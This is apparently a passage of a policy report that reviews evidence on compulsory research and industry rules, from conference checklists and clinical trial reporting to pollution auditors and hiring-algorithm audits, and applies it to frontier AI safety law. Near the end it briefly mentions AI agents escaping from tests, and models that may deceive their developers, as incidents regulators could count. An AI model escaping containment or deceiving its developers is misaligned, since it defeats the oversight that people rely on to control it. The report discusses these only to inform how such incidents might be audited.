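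About 9% of submissions lacked a broader impact statement, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021). Authors had to add one before an accepted paper could be published, so every published paper formally complied.

Researchers put widely varying effort into the statements. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers and found a median length of 138 words. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the issues the statements were meant to address.

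Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 papers (10%) that in effect opted out, which the organisers allowed for work with no foreseeable application. They found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The ambiguity matters little, because the share would have been 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and 11% if they had counted all of them. Encouragingly, 75% of theory papers included at least some attempt at a statement, although theorists had the strongest case for opting out.

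Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements and sorted the contents into themes, since a statement's length doesn't show how thoughtful it is. Some authors listed only benefits. Others copied a sentence that the organisers had suggested for theoretical work: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." In 27 statements, authors argued that their work was too theoretical to have consequences worth reporting. In another 30, authors also called their work theoretical but discussed possible consequences anyway, although this was more demanding and the rule gave them no reason to prefer it.

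Both teams measured what authors wrote, which shows formal compliance and some of the effort behind it, but not whether anyone redesigned an experiment or held back a dataset because of the rule. Ashurst and colleagues also caution that one year, with little official guidance, can't show the full potential of such a rule. In 2021, after that single year, NeurIPS's new organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility.

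### From statements to checklists

NeurIPS had already introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, asking authors for the information that other researchers would need to repeat their work. The same programme included a policy on submitting code and a challenge to reproduce published results, as Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

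Authors' answers were not always accurate. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) reports that 38.8% of NeurIPS 2019 submissions claimed to provide code, but only 27.7% did when reviewers checked. Almost three in ten of the claims failed the check, though some authors may have meant that they would release the code later.

Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklists that authors had submitted to four conferences on language technology in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to say whether their paper reported details such as the computers used and the size of the model, but they didn't have to report those details. Eight of the ten items that could be compared were reported more often than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist was introduced. But researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures were the authors' own claims, so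 some of the improvement may be exaggeration. After the initial rise, the rates hardly changed from one conference to the next.

Reviewers did not treat the checklist as a minimum standard either. Some authors collected new data but did not share it or describe how they collected it, which left reviewers little to assess. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of their papers, compared with about 39% of all submissions.

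The major conferences have kept the checklist approach. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a technical paper on language models, includes a copy of the NeurIPS form. NeurIPS rejects any paper without the form before review. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "NA" and a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers consider the answers, and the final version appears with the paper. ICML, another leading conference, required reviewers in 2026 to comment on how authors dealt with societal impact, according to the review form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

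Magnusson and colleagues recommended making checklists public so that authors would feel more accountable. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, published the checklists for its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 3,214 of these checklists, including 1,809 from the main track. They concluded that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, about 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

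Many authors also contradicted themselves, for example by denying that they had created or used any data or software and then saying they had documented it. The paper's abstract gives the share of checklists with such contradictions as 6%, but the results section lists 281 main-track papers, or 15.5%.

These figures probably overstate the neglect. "Not applicable" may be the right answer for a paper with no plausible misuse, and a short explanation can be good. The contradictions are harder to excuse, because they suggest that many authors filled in the form quickly and that nobody sent it back. Jinnath and Zhao had no earlier, unpublished answers to the same questions for comparison, so they can't rule out that publicity improved the answers without making them good.

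An author could fill in the EMNLP or NeurIPS checklist truthfully and still have used a poor test. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate language technology, such as whether a test supports the conclusions they draw from it. The EMNLP checklist covers eight of these and the NeurIPS checklist six.

### What authors do after a reviewer objects

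Conferences can also ask reviewers to flag ethical concerns, which puts more pressure on authors than a form does. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether these flags changed the research itself. It comes closer to measuring substantive compliance than the other evidence from AI research does.

Nishi and colleagues used submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews even when it rejects a paper. Reviewers flagged 2,498 papers between 2022 and 2026, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later versions of 446 and compared each with the original.

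| What authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The real changes included removing people's identities from data, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected the paper. The next conference would have different reviewers, who might never hear of the earlier reviewers' concerns.

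The sample excludes papers that ICLR accepted, so the 17% doesn't measure how well ethics review works when a conference can still reject a paper. The sample also excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some authors may have been right to change nothing, since usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Some of the 76 might have changed their methods anyway. Only three of the 25 authors Nishi and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, so there is little direct evidence about motives.

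Even so, the concessions disappeared once the reviewers lost their power. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reconsider them. They also suggest reviewing ethics before authors collect data and run experiments, when changes are easier to make.

### Making a grant wait for ethics review

Stanford University tried early review with its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*. Applicants to one of the university's main AI funding programmes describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and applicants cannot receive the money until they complete the process.

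Stanford can guarantee procedural compliance with its review because a project that skips it gets no grant. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced the design of their project. All the respondents were willing to go through it again. These results are promising, but they come from a small group at one university describing their own behaviour, and there was no similar group without the review for comparison. Researchers who hope for further grants from the programme may also be reluctant to criticise its procedures.

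Funders also have to ask about risks. Many already ask applicants about the impact of their research, but Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) note in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the criteria tend to focus on public benefit. Under such a rule, applicants who volunteer a serious risk may only weaken their application.

### A randomised trial of a compulsory checklist

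The best experiment on compulsory forms comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines list what scientists should report about animal studies, including how they housed the animals and whether they assigned treatments at random. Many journals had endorsed the guidelines by 2015, but this had little effect.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, worked with the journal *PLOS ONE* to test a stricter approach. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. The journal told authors in one group they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with page references, before their paper could go forward, and followed its usual procedure for the other. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then examined the 672 papers the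 journal accepted.

| | Usual procedure | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Papers assessed | 340 | 332 |
| Papers that met all 38 requirements | 0 | 0 |
| Median share of relevant requirements met | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Papers that described the animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |

In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 papers came with a completed checklist, a formal compliance rate of 91%. But procedural compliance (reporting what the guidelines prescribe) hardly changed, with clear improvement on only one of the 38 items, living conditions.

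The journal said authors had to complete the checklist, but if they ignored two requests, their paper went forward anyway. Nobody compared completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could give a page number for information that wasn't there.

Hair and colleagues planned the trial to detect large improvements, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on one item, so it could have missed smaller ones. In an exploratory comparison, the share of papers reporting whether scientists had assigned animals at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%. The trial also covered only one journal. It measured what scientists reported about their experiments, not how they ran them, and the scientists received the checklist after the experiments were over.

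Ten journals in the *Nature* group had more success with a compulsory checklist. Hair and colleagues cite research showing that reporting improved significantly more there than at comparable journals. That research wasn't randomised, and the *Nature* journals may differ from the others in other ways. One plausible explanation for the improvement is that the *Nature* journals required the checklist at the first revision, when authors are close to acceptance and have a strong incentive to satisfy the editor.

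### The legal duty to report clinical trials

American law on clinical trials shows that a statute may be no harder to ignore than a journal's email. Since 2007, those who run certain trials of drugs and medical devices have had to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* reports that a 2016 rule enabled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to enforce this requirement with fines.

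DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Only 40.9% had reported by the deadline, and 63.8% had reported at all. Compliance had stopped improving by the middle of 2018. The FDA could impose fines of thousands of dollars a day but had not fined anyone.

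DeVito and colleagues were able to measure procedural compliance unusually well because every report carries a public date. They didn't assess whether the reports were complete or accurate. They also had no comparable group of trials that the law didn't cover, so their figures can't show how much effect the law had.

Comparison with trials outside the law suggests that it had some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' due trials had no summary results on the American website. The website's tracker counted only four of the due trials as subject to the American law, although a court ruling that February had probably brought in more. The large gap between the two studies isn't a fair measure of the law's effect, because British universities had less reason to use an American website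 and could have published their results elsewhere.

Researchers publish results when they get credit for it. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Results appeared in journal articles for 69% of them but on the government registry for only 46%. It is unclear how many of these trials the law covered. Journal articles help scientists get promoted, whereas registry entries help patients and other doctors but do little for the people who prepare them.

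### From a request to a condition of funding

In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked the scientists it funds to put their accepted papers in a free public archive. By its own early count, they submitted fewer than 5% of eligible papers. Congress made submission compulsory from 2008, and compliance rose to roughly 75% by 2012. NIH then announced that from 2013 it would hold back the next instalment of a grant until the papers from that grant were in the archive, and submissions rose sharply again.

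Here procedural and substantive compliance are nearly the same, because the archive gives the public the access that the policy was meant to provide, so the policy is much easier to assess than a rule on ethics or safety. Without a controlled experiment, though, its effect is hard to separate from other changes. Some publishers began to submit papers on behalf of their authors, and free access was becoming more common everywhere. Since July 2025, NIH has required access as soon as a paper is published, whereas authors could previously wait up to a year.

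### Why a funder can succeed where a law fails

Suppose it costs a hospital $3,000 in staff time to post a trial's results, and the fine for not posting them is $500,000. If only one offender in a thousand gets fined, the expected fine is just $500.

Suppose a scientist has to spend an hour putting a paper in an archive before NIH will release $200,000. Waiting only delays the scientist's money, whereas it helps an offender who faces a fine. NIH can withhold the money without investigating, going to court or proving a violation. It already has to review the grant every year, so checking for the papers takes little extra work.

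A scientist who breaks a grant condition also feels the loss directly, because their own project stops. If a hospital is fined, the hospital pays, and the doctor who forgot to post the results may hardly notice. In *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), Goldacre called for audits and for holding individuals accountable for unreported trials, much of which a grant condition does automatically.

The power to withhold something isn't enough to secure compliance, however. NeurIPS and *PLOS ONE* could both refuse any paper, but scientists provided only what they checked for.

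| Rule | What a scientist stood to lose | What the decision-maker checked |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS impact statement | Publication | Whether the section was there |
| *PLOS ONE* checklist | Nothing beyond a short delay | Whether a checklist had arrived |
| Stanford's ethics review | A grant | Whether the researchers had completed the review |
| NIH public access from 2013 | The next instalment of a grant | Whether the paper was in the archive |
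| American trial reporting law | Possible fines, none of them imposed by 2020 | Whether results were on the website, if anyone looked |

Rules enforced by journals also have gaps when scientists can publish elsewhere. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes. Yet only 64% of trials in the California study were registered in advance. Scientists who missed the deadline could try a journal outside the group or one that overlooked the rule.

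### Burden, boilerplate and delay

Researchers often complain that compulsory rules waste their time. In a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, respondents called the NeurIPS statement a "burden". Most had spent less than two hours on it, which is very little compared with the months a typical paper takes. But if the statement changes nothing, even two hours is too much, and thousands of authors had to write one, which reviewers then had to read.

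The delay in the animal trial was also modest. Papers in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six, and took 13 days instead of nine to be assigned an editor. Later stages took about as long as usual. Authors typically needed around six weeks to revise a paper, so few would have noticed the difference. Hair and colleagues objected that the checklist's benefit was too small to justify the extra work, which is a stronger argument against it than the delay.

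Boilerplate is a more serious problem because it can hide the answers that deserve attention. If 900 of 1,000 authors write that their work carries no risk, a reviewer will probably stop reading before reaching the one whose claim is wrong. Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum number of words for each justification, which would mostly produce longer boilerplate. Their other suggestions are more useful. The form could block contradictory answers, and reviewers could look harder at papers that don't discuss risks.

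A shorter list would help too. The ARRIVE guidelines for animal research were popular but had limited effect, and *Revision of the ARRIVE guidelines* describes their developers' plan to rank the items by importance. Editors who can't check all 38 items might be able to check the five most important. Authors might then neglect the other items, although they were already neglecting most of them.

Defenders of these forms argue that they can be useful even when nobody enforces them. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that checklists may matter most to researchers writing their first papers, who learn from them what the field expects. Among the reviewers in their study, 77% found the reproducibility checklist somewhat or very useful. If forms mainly work by teaching newcomers, studies covering a year or two would miss much of the benefit. But the same argument could excuse almost any form that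 has not yet changed anything.

### What carries over to company laboratories

Grants and journals have little influence over large AI developers, but conferences have some, because many company researchers want to publish. In 2020, 6% of NeurIPS papers came from industry alone and another 32% from collaborations between industry and universities. But conferences can review only what authors submit, so reviewers won't see a checklist for a model that a company keeps secret or releases without a paper.

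The failures of mandatory research rules are more relevant to AI safety policies than the successes. *PLOS ONE* authors returned checklists that nobody verified, and their papers hardly improved. California doesn't routinely check developers' transparency reports under SB 53 either. Some NeurIPS authors made false claims about their code, even though reviewers could easily have exposed them. False claims about a company's safety tests would be harder to expose because outsiders don't have that kind of access. However, SB 53 penalises false statements, which should make a company's lawyers more careful than a scientist filling in a form.

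Like the animal checklist, a transparency report also comes too late for anyone to redesign the experiment. A company publishes it at release, when it has already spent its money on training and staff may have used the model for months. Stanford's review suggests that questions about risk have more influence when they are asked before the work starts.

Nishi and colleagues' finding about lost leverage is relevant to Illinois's audits, because a developer that changes auditors is much like a rejected author who finds new reviewers. The public summaries should make it harder for a developer to avoid an earlier auditor's concern by switching, if they describe the concern clearly.

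Companies may be better than universities at meeting a clear legal duty. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of a trial being reported on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and similar organisations. Drug companies have departments that deal with regulators, and they need the FDA's approval to sell their products. Large AI developers also have many lawyers, but in the United States they don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so they have less reason to stay on good terms with one.

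The closest equivalent to a grant inside an AI company is computing time. Researchers can't train or test a large model without it, and someone has to decide which team gets it. Suppose Calder, the hypothetical developer, refused to give a team its next block of computing time until the team had completed the safety tests on its last model and another team had checked them. Like NIH, Calder could enforce the rule by doing nothing, and the researchers who had skipped the tests would have to wait. The weakness is that Calder's executives may want the next model as badly as the researchers do, whereas NIH doesn't profit when a scientist breaks its rule.

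Outsiders could put similar pressure on a developer that needed something from them. A government could refuse to buy a model without independent evidence that the developer had followed its safety framework, and a cloud provider could require the same evidence in a contract for computing power. But a developer with enough other customers or its own data centres could refuse to provide that evidence, just as a scientist with private money can do without NIH funding.

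## What do safety mandates in other industries show?

Mines, factories and chemical plants have had safety rules for much longer than AI developers, and there are enough of these sites for researchers to compare those under a rule with similar ones outside it. The most useful studies isolate one feature of a rule, such as a compulsory plan or an inspection. Compulsory plans reduced pollution for some years, but inspections and independent auditors had clearer effects. The best-studied voluntary code had no detectable benefit.

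### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The main American chemical trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies had to adopt the code to remain members, but no law required it. It contained more than 100 management practices and let each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste, for example, by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and nobody checked their assessments. The association could expel a member for ignoring the code, but it never did in the first decade.

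King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used data on toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and industry.

Firms that joined were dirtier to begin with than comparable firms that didn't. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by roughly 10.8 percentage points. The increase for members was 9.1 points smaller, at only about 1.7 points. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at that total could have credited the code.

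King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded dirty companies from criticism because they could point to the code, while companies outside it attracted more attention and had to improve. But the evidence that the code made its members worse is weak. When the researchers measured firms against their own industry and allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The study also covers only routine pollution, although an accident had done the most damage to the industry's reputation.

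The American nuclear industry also regulates itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the scholar Joseph Rees judged it highly successful. King and Lenox point to three differences: there were fewer companies, they competed less, and a government regulator backed the industry's own inspectors. The institute twice sent that regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

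The chemical association later made external verification a condition of membership, as Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on an outside threat, such as regulation. The Seoul commitments had neither, and were looser even than the early version of Responsible Care, which at least required an annual self-assessment signed by the chief executive.

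### Compulsory plans that companies write themselves

In the 1990s, fourteen American states had laws that required manufacturers to track their toxic chemicals and plan how to use and release less of them. Manufacturers chose their own goals and methods. These laws are the closest precedent for SB 53, which also requires companies to write a plan and leaves most of its content to them.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in states that had planning laws to plants elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 sites. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by more. The extra reduction was about 30%, but it lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. These plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by replacing a solvent.

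The effect may have faded because managers found the easy savings when they wrote their first plan. A manager who has never tracked solvent use may discover a leaking valve and a cheaper substitute in the first review, and very little in the sixth. AI developers might not run out of improvements as quickly, because each new model brings new risks to examine, but their plans would also go out of date sooner.

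The main reason for doubt is that states weren't assigned these laws at random. *Leveraging the Private Sector*, Speir's review of a book on such policies, reports that an earlier analysis by Bennear found releases were already lower in the planning states before the laws took effect. Comparing changes in releases instead of levels accounts for a constant difference between states. It would not account for the difference if pollution in the planning states was already falling faster for some other reason, such as stronger local support for environmental protection.

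The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A drop in reported releases might therefore be partly due to a change in reporting.

SB 53 is stronger than these laws in one respect, because California can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its framework, whereas Massachusetts required manufacturers to make a plan but not to carry it out. However, a manager who was made to look for ways to waste less solvent had a reason to act on them, because they saved the plant money. An AI developer usually loses money if it delays a model to finish a cyberattack test.

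Research on paper mills suggests that a company's attitude can greatly affect how much it pollutes. Robert Kagan studied fourteen pulp mills and sorted their managers by their commitment to the environment before he looked at the pollution data. Speir reports that mills with the most committed managers produced between a quarter and a third as much water pollution as mills whose managers complied reluctantly. Yet the industry's largest improvements came when governments tightened their standards. A law that only requires a plan relies on managers' commitment without the pressure of tighter standards.

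A federal programme requires American chemical plants to plan for accidents, publish worst-case scenarios and report the accidents they have. This is the planning rule that most resembles one for catastrophic AI risk, but it has less evidence behind it. When Speir reviewed the research in 2007, it was still unclear whether the programme had improved safety. Serious accidents are much rarer than the chemical releases Bennear could measure in pounds every year, so the programme's effect on them is harder to detect.

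Specialists who support this kind of law are cautious about it. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that it can work when companies differ from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. But Coglianese and Lazer add that regulators then have to intervene at several stages of production and cope with disagreement about what good management is. Bennear and Coglianese (2012), in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, conclude that flexible approaches "can sometimes work, to some degree". Coglianese and Nash doubt that the gains are large or reliable enough for a society to base its environmental protection on them.

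### Safety records in financial reports

Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records. These records were already on a government website, so any effect of the requirement must come from showing them to a different audience.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to file such reports with mines whose owners did not. The requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. It also reduced labour productivity by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines changed how they worked and didn't just improve their paperwork. Investors' reactions were one likely reason for the change.

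The comparison is imperfect because other listed owners may have come under pressure unrelated to their financial reports. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company, killed 29 people in April 2010, three months before the law passed.

Disclosure can change behaviour even when it reveals nothing new, which is encouraging for AI. An executive who signs a report to investors may pay more attention to a number that previously appeared only on an obscure web page. But government inspectors issued the mines' citations, and a citation or an injury means much the same thing at one mine as at another. AI developers write their own transparency reports and choose their own tests, so if one company reports that its model passed ten cyberattack tasks and another reports 40% on a different set, an investor can't tell which company is safer.

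### Random inspections

Inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect are more dangerous to start with, and a simple comparison with uninspected workplaces is misleading. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect, which let researchers avoid this problem.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The study found no sign that inspections caused job losses or drove companies out of business.

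Both groups were subject to the same safety laws, so the study measures what an inspection added to the laws, not what the laws themselves achieved. That is useful to know about a state such as California, which has a law on AI frameworks but no routine inspections. An inspection raises the chance of discovery in the deterrence condition but doesn't change the fine. An inspector may also help by pointing out a hazard that a manager had not noticed.

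The result comes from hazardous industries in one state, and with 409 pairs the true effect on injuries could be considerably smaller or larger than 9.4%. The inspectors could also check workplaces against detailed rules on matters such as machine guards, while an inspector at an AI laboratory would have little to check against except the company's own framework.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

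The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested an alternative to this arrangement.

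They left about half of the plants under the existing system. For the rest, they made several changes together:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught only about 12% of the violators (7 / 59), even though every plant had an audit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

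Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The legal limits and the regulator were the same as before, but the plants cut pollution because the regulator had started to receive accurate reports.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Random assignment, for instance, might do little without repeat measurements. The reports would also have been less useful to a regulator that ignored them than to Gujarat's, which could shut a plant down.

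This experiment is the most directly relevant to the Illinois audit duty, since AI developers there will choose and pay their auditors. The state could instead collect a fee from developers and assign the auditors itself. Because there are so few qualified auditors, a random draw might often pick the same firm, so repeat checks on a sample of its work would matter more.

Insurers also have an incentive to inspect carefully, because they pay when something goes wrong. After an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,200 people in 1865, an American insurer began to require inspections of the boilers it covered and to study how to build safer ones. But Speir describes cases where insurance failed. When Congress required insurance for underground fuel tanks, small firms said they couldn't afford it, and the states ended up providing the cover, mostly from petrol taxes. Insurers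 were also unwilling to offer discounts for chemical risks they couldn't estimate, and catastrophic AI risk is even harder to estimate.

### What American security rules suggest for AI

The studies above each measure one feature, but a real law combines several. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines seven whole systems of American security rules, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

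Researchers identified four things that a regime needs: an authority with enough expertise and money, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or benefits that depend on compliance. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and more security gaps appeared. SB 53 already has penalties, but it lets developers write most of the requirements and provides little verification. Raising its fines would not address either of those weaknesses.

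The report then sets out four options for AI developers.

| Option | Who would have to take part | Strongest sanction | Likely compliance, according to Mitch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models | Suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
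| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of certification | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low |

The last column contains the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and we can't tell from seven case studies what would have happened without each regime. But the ranking agrees with the evidence from the chemical industry, where a code with no outside checks and, in practice, no sanctions achieved little. Mitch and colleagues also see an advantage in industry certification, because companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them.

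The first option goes well beyond any American law on frontier AI. The government would inspect laboratories in person, test their defences by trying to break into their systems, and receive quarterly risk reports. This option would also cost developers the most, and its strict requirements could keep small firms out. The report deals with security, such as protecting model weights from theft. Its conclusions carry over less easily to whether a model deceives its developer, because officials have very little experience of testing for that, compared with their long experience of testing whether an outsider can steal a file.

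### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City began enforcing an AI audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

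The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and found 18 (about 5%), along with 13 notices to candidates.

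The researchers couldn't conclude that any employer in this 95% had broken the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does. Suppose a company uses software to rank 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50. The company could say that the recruiter makes the decision and post nothing. Its website would look the same as that of a company that uses no software, or one that uses it heavily and ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

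The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

Unlike the students, officials had the power to ask employers how they used their tools, but they rarely did. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer protection department waited for complaints and received two in two years. When state auditors called the city's helpline with concerns about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

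The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they had not established how each company used its software. Even so, the two results were very different, so the law's effect depended heavily on who checked compliance.

A job applicant usually can't tell that software rejected her, let alone that nobody had audited it, so a system that relies on complaints was always likely to receive few. Employees of AI developers know more than job applicants do, but members of the public are in much the same position as the applicants. Developers also have some of the same discretion over scope, such as when deciding whether an updated model needs a transparency report.

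Frontier developers are easier to identify than the New York employers that used hiring software. A regulator can list the companies that train the largest models, whereas New York City would have had to find out which of its many thousands of employers used the software.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

The studies covered hundreds or thousands of sites, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so checking them is easier. California could afford to inspect every large developer several times a year, which would be impossible for every workplace in a hazardous industry, and the nuclear institute shows that close supervision of a small group can work. But AI developers compete hard, unlike nuclear operators, who weren't racing to be first with a new reactor. Averages are also less useful for a small group. A 9.4% drop in injuries across 409 workplaces is a success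 even if some of them got worse, but a law on catastrophic risk can fail because of one company. Gujarat's results are reassuring on this point, since the worst polluters improved most.

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that harm is easier to observe in other industries. Injured workers file claims, and instruments can measure soot in a chimney. Suppose a law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to 95%, so ten years of records would very likely look the same with or without the law. A company's managers would have no better evidence than the public that their precautions were working, which makes the precautions easy to cut. Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as agents escaping from a test. OpenAI's 80 or more cases show that these are common enough to count, but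 companies report them themselves, and a company with better monitoring will find more of them.

Rapid changes in AI weaken some of this evidence more than the rest. A saw guard protects workers for years, and an inspector can learn once what a good one looks like, but a test for dangerous AI abilities may be obsolete after two or three model releases. The California result is therefore weaker evidence about inspections against a fixed list of AI safeguards than about inspections in general. The Gujarat result should apply better to AI, because it concerns the auditor's relationship with the client, which doesn't depend on what the auditor measures.

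Expertise is the hardest thing to transfer to AI. The technicians in Gujarat could reliably check a reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney. But two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree about its abilities because one team is better at drawing them out. If the second team reports a higher score, a regulator can't be sure that the first was careless or dishonest. New York's experience is a warning, because the city gave a technical law to a department that mostly handled consumer complaints.

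Some questions about a frontier developer take much less expertise to answer, though. An inspector with access to the logs could check whether a promised test took place before staff used the model. The evidence from factories and chimneys applies best to checks of that kind, and much less to judging whether the test was good.
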